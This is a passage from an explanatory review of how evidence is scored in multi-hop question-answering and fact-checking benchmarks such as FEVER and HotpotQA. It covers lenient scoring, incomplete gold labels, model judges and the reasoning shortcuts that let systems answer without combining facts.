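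$$\hat{y} = y \quad \text{and} \quad \big(\,y = \text{NEI} \ \text{ or } \ E \subseteq \hat{E} \ \text{ for at least one gold set } E\,\big).$$

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives the right verdict and, where evidence is required, returns a complete set of it. One claim about the Rodney King riots needs two sentences of evidence, so a system that returns only one of them gets no credit, even if its verdict is right.

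Containment requires only that the gold set be among the returned sentences, so irrelevant additions don't lower the score. A system could therefore return entire Wikipedia pages and be fairly sure of including the right sentences. To prevent this, the first FEVER competition limited each answer to five evidence sentences. Nie and colleagues explain that five are enough to settle every claim in the competition's test set.

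Within that limit, a system has good reason to fill all five places. An extra sentence might complete a gold set, and the score doesn't fall if it is useless. The results that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) report in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* show how far teams could go in this direction. The table gives three of the top four entries, in percent:

| Team | Evidence precision | Evidence recall | Verdict accuracy | FEVER score |
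|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC-NLP (1st) | 42.27 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group (2nd) | 22.16 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 |
| Papelo (4th) | 92.18 | 50.02 | 61.08 | 57.36 |

Nearly four in five of the sentences the UCL group cited were not gold evidence, but the group still finished second in the competition. A far higher share of Papelo's citations were gold evidence, which gave it the best evidence F1 (64.85, against 34.97 for UCL), but it found a complete set of evidence much less often. Someone who has to check the evidence by hand might well prefer Papelo's system. Lenient scoring has some merit, though, because annotators missed some valid evidence, so a sentence outside the gold sets isn't always wrong.

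Extra sentences can still do harm indirectly if they lead the system to choose the wrong verdict. When Thorne and colleagues removed the sentence-selection step from their baseline and gave it whole pages, its verdict accuracy on the development set fell from 52.09% to 41.57%.

A program can also get a FEVER score of 33.33% without reading anything, by answering NEI every time, because a third of the test claims are NEI and those need no evidence. Eight of the competition's 23 teams scored lower than that. A score of 40% is therefore a weaker sign that a system finds the right evidence than it might seem, and it helps to have separate results for the Supported and Refuted claims, which do need evidence.

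Some papers report a measure called strict accuracy, which is easy to confuse with the FEVER score. In some of them, it requires the right verdict and only one gold sentence, rather than a complete gold set. A system that gave the right verdict on the Rodney King claim would pass even if it found only the sentence about Los Angeles County's population, which doesn't mention the riots. This version of strict accuracy is easier to pass than the FEVER score only on multi-hop claims, where a gold set has more than one sentence.

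### What the first systems scored

On HotpotQA's distractor test set, Yang and colleagues' own model gave the exact answer to 45.46% of questions, but its joint exact match, which requires both the answer and the evidence to be exactly right, was only 12.04%. About a quarter of its correct answers (26%) therefore came with exactly the gold evidence. Its evidence matched exactly on 22.24% of all questions, which implies a rate of 19% when the answer was not an exact match. Exact evidence was thus only slightly more common when the answer was right, as one might expect from a model in which one component answers and another picks the sentences.

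The model's joint exact match of 12.04% was low, but 100% was not a realistic target, since crowd workers matched each other exactly only about half the time. On joint F1, which gives partial credit for overlap, the workers scored 82.55 and the model 41.37. In the full-wiki setting, where the model also had to find the paragraphs, its joint exact match was 2.63% and its joint F1 was 17.85.

FEVER's first baseline gave the right verdict on 50.91% of test claims, and on 31.87% when Thorne and colleagues also required a complete set of evidence. The second figure is slightly below what a program that always answers NotEnoughInfo (NEI) would get. NEI claims don't require evidence, so the 19-point drop comes entirely from the other two-thirds of claims. On about 29% of those, the system gave the right verdict without a complete set of evidence.

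The FEVER baseline's errors came mostly from its search for evidence. It picked five pages, and then five sentences from them, based on how similar their wording was to the claim. This returned a complete gold set for 45.89% of the claims that needed one. Thorne and colleagues checked 961 of the baseline's failures by hand. It had found no correct evidence in 58% of them, and had found suitable evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion in only 14%.

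Both results are now outdated as measures of ability, but they remain useful as early demonstrations of how much answer-only scores can hide. On both benchmarks, the system answered correctly much more often than it could support its answer with the required evidence.

### Asking a language model for its sources

The HotpotQA baseline estimated a probability for every sentence, so its evidence was simple to score. Today's language models write text, so a tester has to ask them for citations in a form that a program can check. Testers usually do this by labeling each piece of the input. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) label each sentence with its paragraph's title and its position in that paragraph, then ask the model for an answer and a list of labels. For the Malfunkshun question, the model might return the title *Return to Olympus* with the number 2. A program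 can then look up the sentence and compare the list with the supporting facts. It can also reject labels that don't exist, but it can't determine whether a real sentence supports the answer.

A score obtained this way depends partly on whether the model follows the format. In Diehl and Lim's experiments, 2.8% to 20% of the outputs from a baseline using Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 were unreadable, depending on the dataset, and the averages included them. Their new method seemed to raise answer F1 on MuSiQue by 11.16 points over this baseline, but the gain was 3.76 points on the 800 questions where both outputs were readable. Evidence scores from the same runs are affected too, because an unreadable output contains no usable citation.

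Other tests check only which documents a model cites. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, ten passages with tags such as R0 and R1, and told it to place the tags in its answer. It could cite at most two passages. They then compared the titles of the cited passages with those of the gold paragraphs and calculated an F1 score, which they call citation fidelity. On all 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's distractor validation set, citation fidelity averaged 71.55% and answer accuracy was 53.53%.

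No question can add more than one point to either total, so on at least 18% of questions the model must have cited at least one right title but given an answer that was marked wrong. Some of those answers may have been marked wrong only for their wording, because Faizan and Alharthi score answers with a simple text comparison. They say that their accuracy figure is not comparable with official HotpotQA results.

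Matching by title is a much easier test than matching by sentence. A model that cites *Return to Olympus* and Mother Love Bone gets a perfect score on the Malfunkshun question whatever it took from them, even if it relied on sentence 3 and answered "Pearl Jam". Faizan and Alharthi call a title match necessary but not sufficient for a faithful citation. Scores for documents and for passages within them can also move in opposite directions. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tests citations on other question-answering datasets. In that paper, a change of method with a Qwen model lowered the score for citing the right documents from 58.08 to 49.25 but raised the score for citing the right passages within them from 6.18 to 24.23.

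A third approach does not use citations. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate every sentence from 0 to 1 for relevance, then measures how well the ratings rank the gold sentences. The measure, average precision, is the average of the precision values at each gold sentence's position in the ranking. If a model ranked the Malfunkshun sentences 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 4 and then the rest, the values would be 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/6, for an average of 0.93. Placing sentence 3 above sentences 2 and 4 lowers the score only slightly.

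On HotpotQA, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a mean score over all questions of 0.749 with a hand-written prompt and 0.839 when Huang and colleagues averaged its ratings from four prompts with different worked examples. The model was the same in both cases, so part of a model's apparent skill at finding evidence comes from the prompt. This measure can't replace joint F1 because it doesn't show how many sentences the model would have cited or what it would have answered.

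### Evidence scores in 2026

Few sentence-level evidence scores are available for the strongest models of late 2026. Huang and colleagues tested a fairly recent model, GPT-5.6-terra, on samples of 500 questions, but they used their ranking measure. Most results from measures closer to HotpotQA's original scoring are for small or older models.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Compiled Memory*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HotpotQA questions with the usual ten paragraphs. They work at a company whose system rewrites a model's instructions based on earlier mistakes, and the table below gives the models' scores before any rewriting. Their "joint F1" multiplies the answer F1 by the evidence F1, so it differs slightly from the official measure.

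Barati and colleagues used XHotpotQA, a harder version of HotpotQA in which the questions and paragraphs are translated into a mixture of 24 languages. A question in Portuguese may need one paragraph in Swedish and another in Dutch. Their best system has two parts, both based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on such mixtures. One selects sentences from all the paragraphs, and the other answers the question using only those sentences.

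| System | Answer F1 | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' 2018 model | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| GPT-4o (Rhodes and Kang) | 78.07 | 60.01 | 48.64 (product) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Rhodes and Kang) | 81.69 | 63.10 | 52.61 (product) |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (Diehl and Lim's method) | 74.05 | 68.67 | not given |
| Haiku 4.5 (Diehl and Lim's method) | 72.64 | 74.50 | not given |
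| Two Llama 3.1 8B models, 24 languages (Barati and colleagues) | 51.62 | 84.23 | 40.49 |

The systems were tested on different samples, prompts and languages, so the table does not rank them. Still, it is odd that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores more than 20 points higher than the 2018 model on answers but has a slightly lower evidence F1. It matched the gold evidence exactly more often, on 36.73% of questions against 22.24%, so its citations must have been further off when they missed. The system with the highest evidence F1 in the table has the lowest answer F1.

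A likely reason is that the 2018 model and Barati and colleagues' selector both learned from thousands of questions with marked supporting facts. This would have taught them which sentences are relevant and also which ones HotpotQA's workers tended to mark, including useful but unnecessary ones like sentence 4 in the Malfunkshun example. A language model given only instructions has to guess at these habits. If it leaves out sentence 4, its evidence F1 drops, even though a careful reader might consider its citation better.

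Rhodes and Kang's experiment with rewritten instructions fits this explanation. One rule their system derived from GPT-4o's mistakes was to cite the sentence containing the compared value and leave out introductory sentences. When they gave all the rules to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its evidence F1 rose from 63.10 to 65.47, while its answer F1 barely changed (from 81.69 to 82.01, within chance). So evidence agreement can improve without any measurable change in how well a model answers. But the new instructions were longer, and Rhodes and Kang did not test whether extra length alone would have the same effect.

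A method can also score higher on evidence but lower on answers. Diehl and Lim compared two methods using GPT-4.1 Mini on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the first, the model tried again after a wrong answer, for up to five attempts in total, using feedback it had written on what went wrong. In the second, which was Diehl and Lim's own, the model collected paragraphs and then answered in a separate step in which it saw only the question and the collected text. The retry method had a higher evidence F1 (74.97 against 72.67), but its answer F1 was about 16 points lower (58.97 against 74.89).

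In Barati and colleagues' system, the answering model sees only the selected sentences. The selection matched the gold evidence exactly on 57.42% of questions, the answer was exactly right on 37.04%, and both were right on 22.03%. The system therefore answered correctly 38% of the time when it had exactly the gold sentences and 35% of the time when it did not. Many of the inexact selections probably contained everything needed for the answer, even when they lacked a gold sentence. In other cases, the model may have already known the answer. Barati and colleagues point out that telling these cases apart would require inspecting the individual questions, and their archive no longer has the complete set of outputs from these runs.

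## Is the gold evidence the only right evidence?

A model can lose points for its evidence without making a mistake. Suppose a model in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting finds a sentence in an article on Andrew Wood saying that he sang in Malfunkshun before joining Mother Love Bone. It answers "Malfunkshun" and cites that sentence along with sentence 7, which says he died just before the release of "Apple". Those two sentences are enough to answer the question. But only sentence 7 is among the five supporting facts, so the model's evidence gets a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1/5 and an F1 of 0.29.

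The evidence a model uses can differ from the gold evidence because the model reached the answer in a different way, because another sentence repeats what a gold sentence states, or because annotators disagree about which sentences an answer needs.

### What FEVER's annotators missed

To check how complete FEVER's evidence was, Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators redo 1% of the data with no suggested time limit, searching all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Compared with the experts' annotations, the ordinary ones had a precision of 95.42% and a recall of 72.36%, so they missed more than a quarter of the evidence the experts found.

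Part of this gap comes from the guidelines, which told annotators to mark only the first of several equivalent list entries. Most low-recall cases were claims like "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about individual films. A system that cites only an unmarked sentence about one of his films has proved the claim but gets no credit.

The missing evidence affected the scores of FEVER's first baseline. In 210 of the 961 failures that Thorne and colleagues examined (21.85%), the baseline had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. Probably fewer than 210 were unfairly marked as failures, because an answer also needed the right verdict to count as correct, and only 274 of the 961 had it. In five cases the new evidence contradicted the gold evidence. Some of these contradictions came from confusing one entity with another, and others from inconsistencies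 in Wikipedia, where one page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st largest and another 42nd.

After the first FEVER competition, Thorne and colleagues set out to add valid evidence found by the competing systems to the dataset. Volunteers from the teams and three of the organisers read a sample of this evidence, and had made 1,003 annotations on 618 claims by the time of the competition report. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled Supported or Refuted, 280 of which were single sentences. They also found evidence for or against 87 claims labelled NotEnoughInfo. On those claims, a system that found and understood the evidence would have lost credit for its verdict as well.

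These numbers show that a wrong NEI label is a more serious problem than an incomplete list of sentences. They don't give an error rate for all of FEVER, because the sampling favoured claims that many systems had got wrong.

This makes some recent results hard to interpret. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a fact-checking system that uses a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on claims that included 65 NEI claims from FEVER and its deliberately difficult successor, FEVER 2.0. The system labelled 49 of the 65 correctly when it could search only a small store of gold sentences, but 14 when it could search all of Wikipedia. Nearly all its errors with Wikipedia were verdicts of Supported or Refuted. The model may have read too much into loosely related pages, or it may have found evidence that the annotators had missed. The researchers did not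 check which, and they treat the drop only as lower agreement with the labels.

### Other routes to the same answer

HotpotQA accepts just one list of supporting facts for each question. Crowd workers scored only 52.30 on joint exact match and 82.55 on joint F1, and they would have done worse if scored the same way as a model. Yang and colleagues used the closest match among several new workers, whereas a model has to match one particular worker.

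Yang and colleagues also scored each example by the best match between any two workers, which raised joint exact match to 84.60 and joint F1 to 96.37. So on about 15% of the examples, no two workers gave both the same answer and the same list of facts. A model can't determine which of several reasonable lists the original worker recorded.

Such disagreements may concern only helpful extras, like sentence 4 in the Malfunkshun example. Someone has to read the mismatched citations to find out how often they contain a complete argument of their own. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reports such a check on 960 outputs from language agents in which the answer was correct but the cited support didn't match the gold set. The outputs came from four methods, with 120 per method on HotpotQA and 120 on MuSiQue. A citation counted as a valid alternative only if passages the agent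 had seen formed a complete chain that proved the answer.

| Dataset | Valid alternatives | Lowest method | Highest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 98 of 480 (20%) | 17 of 120 (14%) | 33 of 120 (28%) |
| MuSiQue | 80 of 480 (17%) | 11 of 120 (9%) | 27 of 120 (23%) |

About four in five of the mismatched citations lacked a complete argument, so the gold labels were right to reject them. The differences between methods are more worrying, because if one method's mismatches are valid twice as often as another's, fixed labels will understate or hide its lead. With 120 outputs per method, each method's share of valid mismatches could be off by about five to eight percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

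Labels for intermediate steps have the same problem. *ConRAG* tests whether a system recovers the links in MuSiQue's and 2WikiMultiHopQA's gold chains, and it counts a valid alternative path between the same two entities as false. More detailed labels therefore create more points where a model can differ from them and still reason correctly.

### Is the gold evidence useful to readers?

We can avoid this problem by asking whether a citation helps a reader judge the answer, regardless of what the annotators marked. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) argue in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* that HotpotQA's scores measure this badly. A model can get half marks for its evidence while omitting the sentence that contains its answer, and no marks for citing the sentence it misread, as in the "Pearl Jam" example.

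They propose two scores that need no gold evidence. The fact-removal score, FARM, measures whether the model's answer depends on the sentences it cites. A tester removes up to $k$ cited sentences, starting with those the model rates most relevant, and records the share of questions on which the answer changes, $c_{\text{rel}}(k)$. The tester then does the same with sentences the model did not cite, which gives $c_{\text{irr}}(k)$. The score is

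$$\text{FARM}(k) = \frac{c_{\text{rel}}(k)}{1 + c_{\text{irr}}(k)}.$$

It is high if answers change when cited sentences disappear and stay the same when other sentences do. (If the remaining text repeats a deleted fact, though, the answer may survive even when the model did use the cited sentence.)

The answer-location score, LocA, only checks where the answer appears. If $A$ is the number of answers, $I$ the number that lie inside the cited sentences and $O$ the number that lie outside them, then

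$$\text{LocA} = \frac{I}{A + O}.$$

If a model answers "Malfunkshun" and cites sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7, LocA counts the answer as outside the cited sentences, because only sentence 1 contains the name. If the model cites 1, 4, 6 and 7, LocA counts the answer as inside, even though nothing in those sentences links Wood to the band. Both citations have an evidence F1 of 0.89, but LocA detects only the first gap. It also can't detect when a model recalls an answer and then cites a sentence containing it.

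Schuff and colleagues applied both scores to an existing HotpotQA model and two variants of their own. In the first variant, the part that answers receives only the sentences the model selected as evidence. The second was trained with an extra penalty for answers and evidence that don't fit together. In a user study, 40 participants each saw 25 questions with answers and evidence from one of the three models or from the gold annotations, and judged whether each answer was correct.

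| Model | Joint F1 | FARM(4) | LocA | Correct judgements by readers | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 52.51 | 66.20 | 60.49 | baseline | baseline |
| Answers from selected sentences only | 50.71 | 75.54 | 70.60 | +9.17% | −9.25% |
| Extra training penalty | 49.66 | 73.32 | 67.92 | +10.79% | −6.43% |

Joint F1 ranks the three models in the reverse order of how well readers judged their answers. FARM(4) and LocA correctly rank the models by how often readers accepted wrong answers, which may be the most serious kind of error, but they swap the top two models on correct judgements overall.

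Three models are very few for comparing rankings. They have only six possible orders, so a score that ranked them at random would have a one-in-six chance of matching a human measure exactly and the same chance of reversing it. Schuff and colleagues compared 19 automatic scores with 10 human measures. Of these 190 comparisons, 62 were exact matches or reversals, and chance alone would give about 63. The study is good evidence that a higher joint F1 need not help readers, but much weaker evidence that FARM and LocA would pick the better model in general.

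### Fifteen systems and 75 raters

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) tested more systems than the first study. In it, 75 crowd workers rated 15 sets of answers and evidence. Ten came from systems submitted to HotpotQA's leaderboard, and five were artificial combinations of gold, random or complete material. Five workers rated each system, and each worker saw 25 questions from a pool of 100. They rated how much the evidence helped them decide whether the answer was correct (utility) and understand how the model had reached it (consistency). They also rated the usability of the whole system.

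To compare these ratings with the automatic scores, Schuff and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$. If $C$ pairs of systems come in the same order on both measures and $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

for $n$ systems. A $\tau$ of 0.5 means that three pairs in four have the same order. Most of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below that. Joint F1 had a moderate correlation with consistency.

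The individual ratings are more informative than the correlations:

| System | Joint F1 | Utility (1 to 7) | Usability (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers and gold evidence | 1.00 | 6.2 | 83.3 |
| FE2H on ALBERT (best of the ten real systems) | 0.77 | 6.2 | 97.5 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| Gold answers, every sentence cited | 0.12 | 5.6 | 85.8 |
| Random answers, gold evidence | 0.02 | 5.4 | 20.8 |
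| Gold answers, random evidence | 0.00 | 2.4 | 15.8 |

Readers easily spotted random evidence but hardly distinguished between competent systems. Seven of the ten real systems had average utility ratings between 6.1 and 6.3, although their joint F1 ranged from 0.59 to 0.77. The gold annotations tied for ninth of the 15 in usability. When gold evidence accompanied a random answer, joint F1 was close to zero, but readers still rated the evidence fairly useful, presumably because it helped them see that the answer was wrong.

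Fifteen systems are still too few to estimate the strength of a correlation well. If a score and a rating were unrelated, $\tau$ over 15 systems would fall outside ±0.38 about one time in twenty, and over the ten real systems the limit would be ±0.49. A value of 0.4 is therefore compatible with anything from almost no relation to a fairly strong one. Disagreement among the raters (weighted kappa was 0.30 for utility and 0.33 for consistency) also adds noise, which tends to make any real correlation look weaker.

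Schuff and colleagues also found that the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings fell over three years of submissions, from moderate to low and even negative. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. That is plausible, but a 12-month window contains only a few of the ten real systems. If newer systems also have similar scores, their ranking may be mostly noise.

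LocA was not an especially good measure in this study either. The system S2G-large had the third-best usability rating but a LocA of only 0.12. Its answer F1 was 0.80 and its evidence F1 was 0.88, so it is hard to believe that nearly all its answers lay outside the cited sentences. This version of LocA searched for the answer as a string of text, and may have missed answers because of a difference in formatting.

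The ratings can't show whether any of these systems used the evidence it cited, because Schuff and colleagues assumed faithfulness and asked only about qualities a reader can judge without access to the model.

### Making the labels more complete

A benchmark can accept several gold sets per item, as FEVER does, but this covers only the alternatives that annotators come across while labeling. Finding the rest takes far longer than the two or three minutes per claim that FEVER's guidelines suggested, and a list of 34 film credits adds little to what we learn about a model.

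Checking only the evidence that systems return takes less work than annotating all the valid evidence in advance. Thorne and colleagues recommended this when they released FEVER, since they did not think complete annotation was feasible. But each round of checking needs more human labour and changes the answer key, so anyone comparing old and new scores has to rescore the old outputs. The additions also favour the systems whose outputs people checked, because a later system gets no credit for good evidence that none of the earlier ones returned.

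Models can do some of the checking. For *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 13 people marked the relevant pages, regions and facts for 1,124 questions about long PDF documents. A model then helped to check the annotations, and two senior members from outside the annotation team settled the remaining problems. This should catch many oversights without much extra work. But a model may point annotators towards the kind of evidence that similar models tend to find, which would give those models an advantage in the test.

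Another option is to write the test so that no alternative evidence can exist. *REALHOP* (2026) replaces the answers in MuSiQue questions with newly coined names attached to invented entities, so no other text about the original entities can supply the answer. It also adds competing sentences that resemble the evidence but must not prove the required fact. Two annotators checked 100 of its 790 items and agreed on 95. After a third settled the other five, two items still had a faulty gold chain, both because a pronoun referred to the wrong thing. That error rate is low, but the text is artificial, so success on it is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a source as repetitive as Wikipedia.

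### Judging what the text supports

A person or a model can check whether the cited text entails the answer instead of comparing sentence numbers. The text entails the answer if anyone who accepts the text should accept the answer too. This method gives credit for any sufficient passage, wherever it comes from.

This matters most on the open web, where many pages may report the same fact. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real-world claims, records its evidence as questions with answers drawn from web pages. Pavlíček and colleagues took 100 of its claims and looked for the annotators' cited pages in the archived collection that the system could search. Of the 99 claims with a cited page, only 39 had all their pages there. The system still reached the right verdict on 23 of the other 60. Some of these verdicts may have been lucky, since two-thirds of the claims are Refuted, but other pages may well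 have contained enough evidence. All 23 would have failed under a score that required the annotators' own pages.

Ev2R, an evaluator for this kind of evidence, uses a language model to break evidence into short factual statements and check how far the retrieved and reference evidence support each other. A system can therefore cite a different page or use different wording without losing credit. It can still lose credit for a sound argument from facts that the reference evidence doesn't mention, so the score still depends on the gold evidence.

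A direct test of entailment does remove it, but people don't always agree on what a text entails. For *StepGap* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each of 181 reasoning steps from 82 multi-hop questions. They agreed fairly well on whether there was a gap (kappa 0.704), but less well on the category "missing bridge" (kappa 0.43), in which the evidence concerns the right entity but does not entail the step. This kind of difficult case is common, and it is where a judge of entailment most needs to be reliable.

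Model judges also differ from annotators in how much proof they require. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests, the system retrieved a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film. The annotators had accepted this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film, but the model answered NEI, which is defensible because a film can be both. On several AVeriTeC claims, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators labelled these claims Refuted, while the model's stated objection was that the passages contained nothing about the event itself.

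The choice of judge makes a large difference. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models identical evidence for 215 claims that annotators had labelled Supported or Refuted. The models returned a final verdict of "not enough information" on between 17 and 82 of the claims. Nobody had checked whether the evidence was sufficient, so the lowest number isn't necessarily the best. But citation scores from different judges in this group would not be comparable.

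The scoring rule can matter as much. In DocScope, a model judge decides whether the regions a system cites cover each gold region fully, cover it imprecisely or miss it. Feng and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were closer to human decisions than a geometric measure of overlap was. Yet Claude Opus 4.7's F1 for regions was 42.9 when only full coverage counted and 63.0 when imprecise coverage counted too.

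Judging content can also expose passages that match the labels but don't help. For each hop of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) checks whether the system retrieved the gold paragraph and whether a model judge finds the needed fact in the retrieved passages. The judge found the fact for only 49.1% of hops. According to the paper, nearly half of the failures would remain even if the system always retrieved the gold paragraph. Some of these may be the judge's errors, but a check that only matched paragraph titles would have missed all of them.

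### Why benchmarks keep fixed labels

Fixed labels have gaps, but a program can use them to check sentence numbers for thousands of questions at almost no cost, and it gives the same output the same score every time. Model judges sometimes score the same output differently. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run with identical requests and settings meant to remove randomness, 20 of 293 verdicts changed. The changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy moved by only one claim on each dataset, but they would matter more to someone who wanted to know whether a model had improved on particular questions.

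Fixed labels also remain usable when the rest of the benchmark changes. Barati and colleagues could translate HotpotQA's paragraphs into 24 languages and keep the original supporting facts, because each fact is recorded only as a paragraph and a sentence number. An entailment judge would have had to be reliable in all 24 languages. In November 2026, *QueryFlow* (2026) still used HotpotQA's original annotations as its target evidence, after replacing the annotated sentences with the documents that contain them.

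If missing labels lower every system's score by about the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. The 960-output audit suggests that this assumption can fail, and its method offers a way to test the assumption without having people read every mismatch. A researcher can score every answer against the fixed labels and then have people read a random sample of the mismatches from each system. A sample of 120 outputs per system is large enough to reveal a big difference in how often the labels reject good evidence, but not a difference of two or three points.

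## Can a model answer a multi-hop question without combining the facts?

A model can match the gold evidence exactly without combining the facts in it. It may have found each fact separately, or it may have needed only one of them. For example, a reader can answer the Malfunkshun question from the paragraph on *Return to Olympus* alone, which states that Malfunkshun's singer, Andrew Wood, was later in Mother Love Bone and died in 1990. The detail about "Apple" would matter only if another member of Mother Love Bone had died too.

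Researchers call this a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without the reasoning the question was meant to require. In 2019, three teams independently found a great many shortcuts in HotpotQA.

### One paragraph at a time

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The model, based on the 2018 language model BERT, read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each one, it produced a possible answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then gave the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score.

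This model reached an answer F1 of 67.08 in the distractor setting. The best published system at the time scored 69.76, so a score in the high sixties did not show that a system could reason across paragraphs.

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a Congolese nature reserve. One gold paragraph identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the other gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. The eight distractors describe other nature reserves, a French village with fossil beds and some small islands. Since only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, a reader can pick it out without finding out what the reserve protects.

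This is probably because HotpotQA's distractors came from a keyword search, and the most distinctive words in this question are the reserve's name. The search therefore returned plausible alternatives for the first hop, which a reader can skip, but none for the second.

Min and colleagues also cut each question to five words, beginning with the question word. The bonobo question became "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell to 52.13, so it could still answer many questions without the part that was supposed to require the first hop.

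People can use these shortcuts too. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who had all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.37, and those who had the paragraph containing the answer but not the other gold paragraph scored 82.06. Even so, the first group may well have read both gold paragraphs and combined them, as the question writers intended.

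### Weak distractors and redundant conditions

To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needs when the ten paragraphs are given:

| What a reader needs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both gold paragraphs | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? |
| One paragraph, because no distractor offers a rival answer | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
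| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| One paragraph, because the question has only one step | 8% | When did a certain album by the band Poison come out? |

The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. The bonobo question belongs in the second row, and better distractors could turn it into a multi-hop question. They wouldn't help with the Kaiser Ventures question, because the company had only one founder and he can be identified without the rest of the description. The Malfunkshun question has the same problem.

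Because the sample had only 100 questions, the true share that needs both paragraphs could be between about 18% and 36%. That is still far below the 92% of development questions that Yang and colleagues judged to be multi-hop. The two teams seem to have measured different things, since a question can describe two steps but need only one once a reader sees which paragraphs are available.

The students' score dropped by only 5 points, which is also hard to reconcile with the 27%. If they had been guessing between two or three candidates on those questions, it should have dropped by about 12 to 16 points. Some students may have already known the answers, and both samples are small.

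Comparison questions are harder to answer without combining facts. To say whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, a reader needs both birth dates. On questions of this kind, the single-paragraph model scored 54.46, about the same as random guessing.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested two models that scored each sentence without seeing any other and then picked the one most likely to contain the answer. The better model picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question, for example, asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence placing the Oberoi Group's head office in Delhi shares so much wording with the question that a model can find it without learning how the family and the company are connected.

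Picking a sentence is easier than giving an answer, and Chen and Durrett acknowledge that a sentence may contain several plausible answers. They also tested a multiple-choice version of HotpotQA with ten options per question. A model that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.01% of the time, compared with 70.01% for a model that could also read the paragraphs. The wrong options were random names from the text, so many were probably the wrong type of answer, but the result shows that a good score may depend very little on reading the paragraphs.

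### Adding documents that block the shortcut

These experiments show that shortcuts exist. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, asked whether ordinary models take them, and found shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions. One question was what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. The reader is supposed to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel and then find that he was voted the World's Best Goalkeeper. But only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer without working out who the father is.

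To block the shortcut, Jiang and Bansal used a program to copy the paragraph containing the answer, replace the answer with something similar, such as "World's Best Defender", and replace the names linking the two gold paragraphs with the title of an unrelated article. The new paragraph is then about somebody else, so it doesn't contradict the correct answer. The program also added a real paragraph with that title, in case a model learned to ignore titles that appeared only once. In a check of 50 examples, none of the added documents contradicted the original answer.

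The exact-match score of a model like Yang and colleagues' fell from 42.32 to 26.67 when these documents replaced ordinary distractors. In 96.3% of the new errors, the model's answer included text from an added document. Jiang and Bansal concluded that the model had been exploiting shortcuts "instead of actually performing the multi-hop reasoning".

That may be true, but the drop doesn't prove it. A model that does look for Schmeichel's father might still mix up several near-copies of the paragraph it needs, especially if it wasn't trained on such copies. Jiang and Bansal also tested their own model, which was designed to reason in two steps. It did better overall, but its score fell by almost as much, from 47.68 to 34.71.

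Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the paragraphs that their single-paragraph model rated most likely to contain an answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but rose to 60.10 after it was trained on distractors chosen in the same way. The model can't combine paragraphs, so it must have recovered by using other cues. Most of the original fall therefore came from the distractors being unfamiliar, and most of the questions still did not need two hops.

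A score that stays steady when documents are added is also ambiguous. One HotpotQA question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. A single sentence names the film, the director and the producers, so a model that reads only that sentence can answer the question, and the added documents don't affect it.

### Splitting the supporting facts

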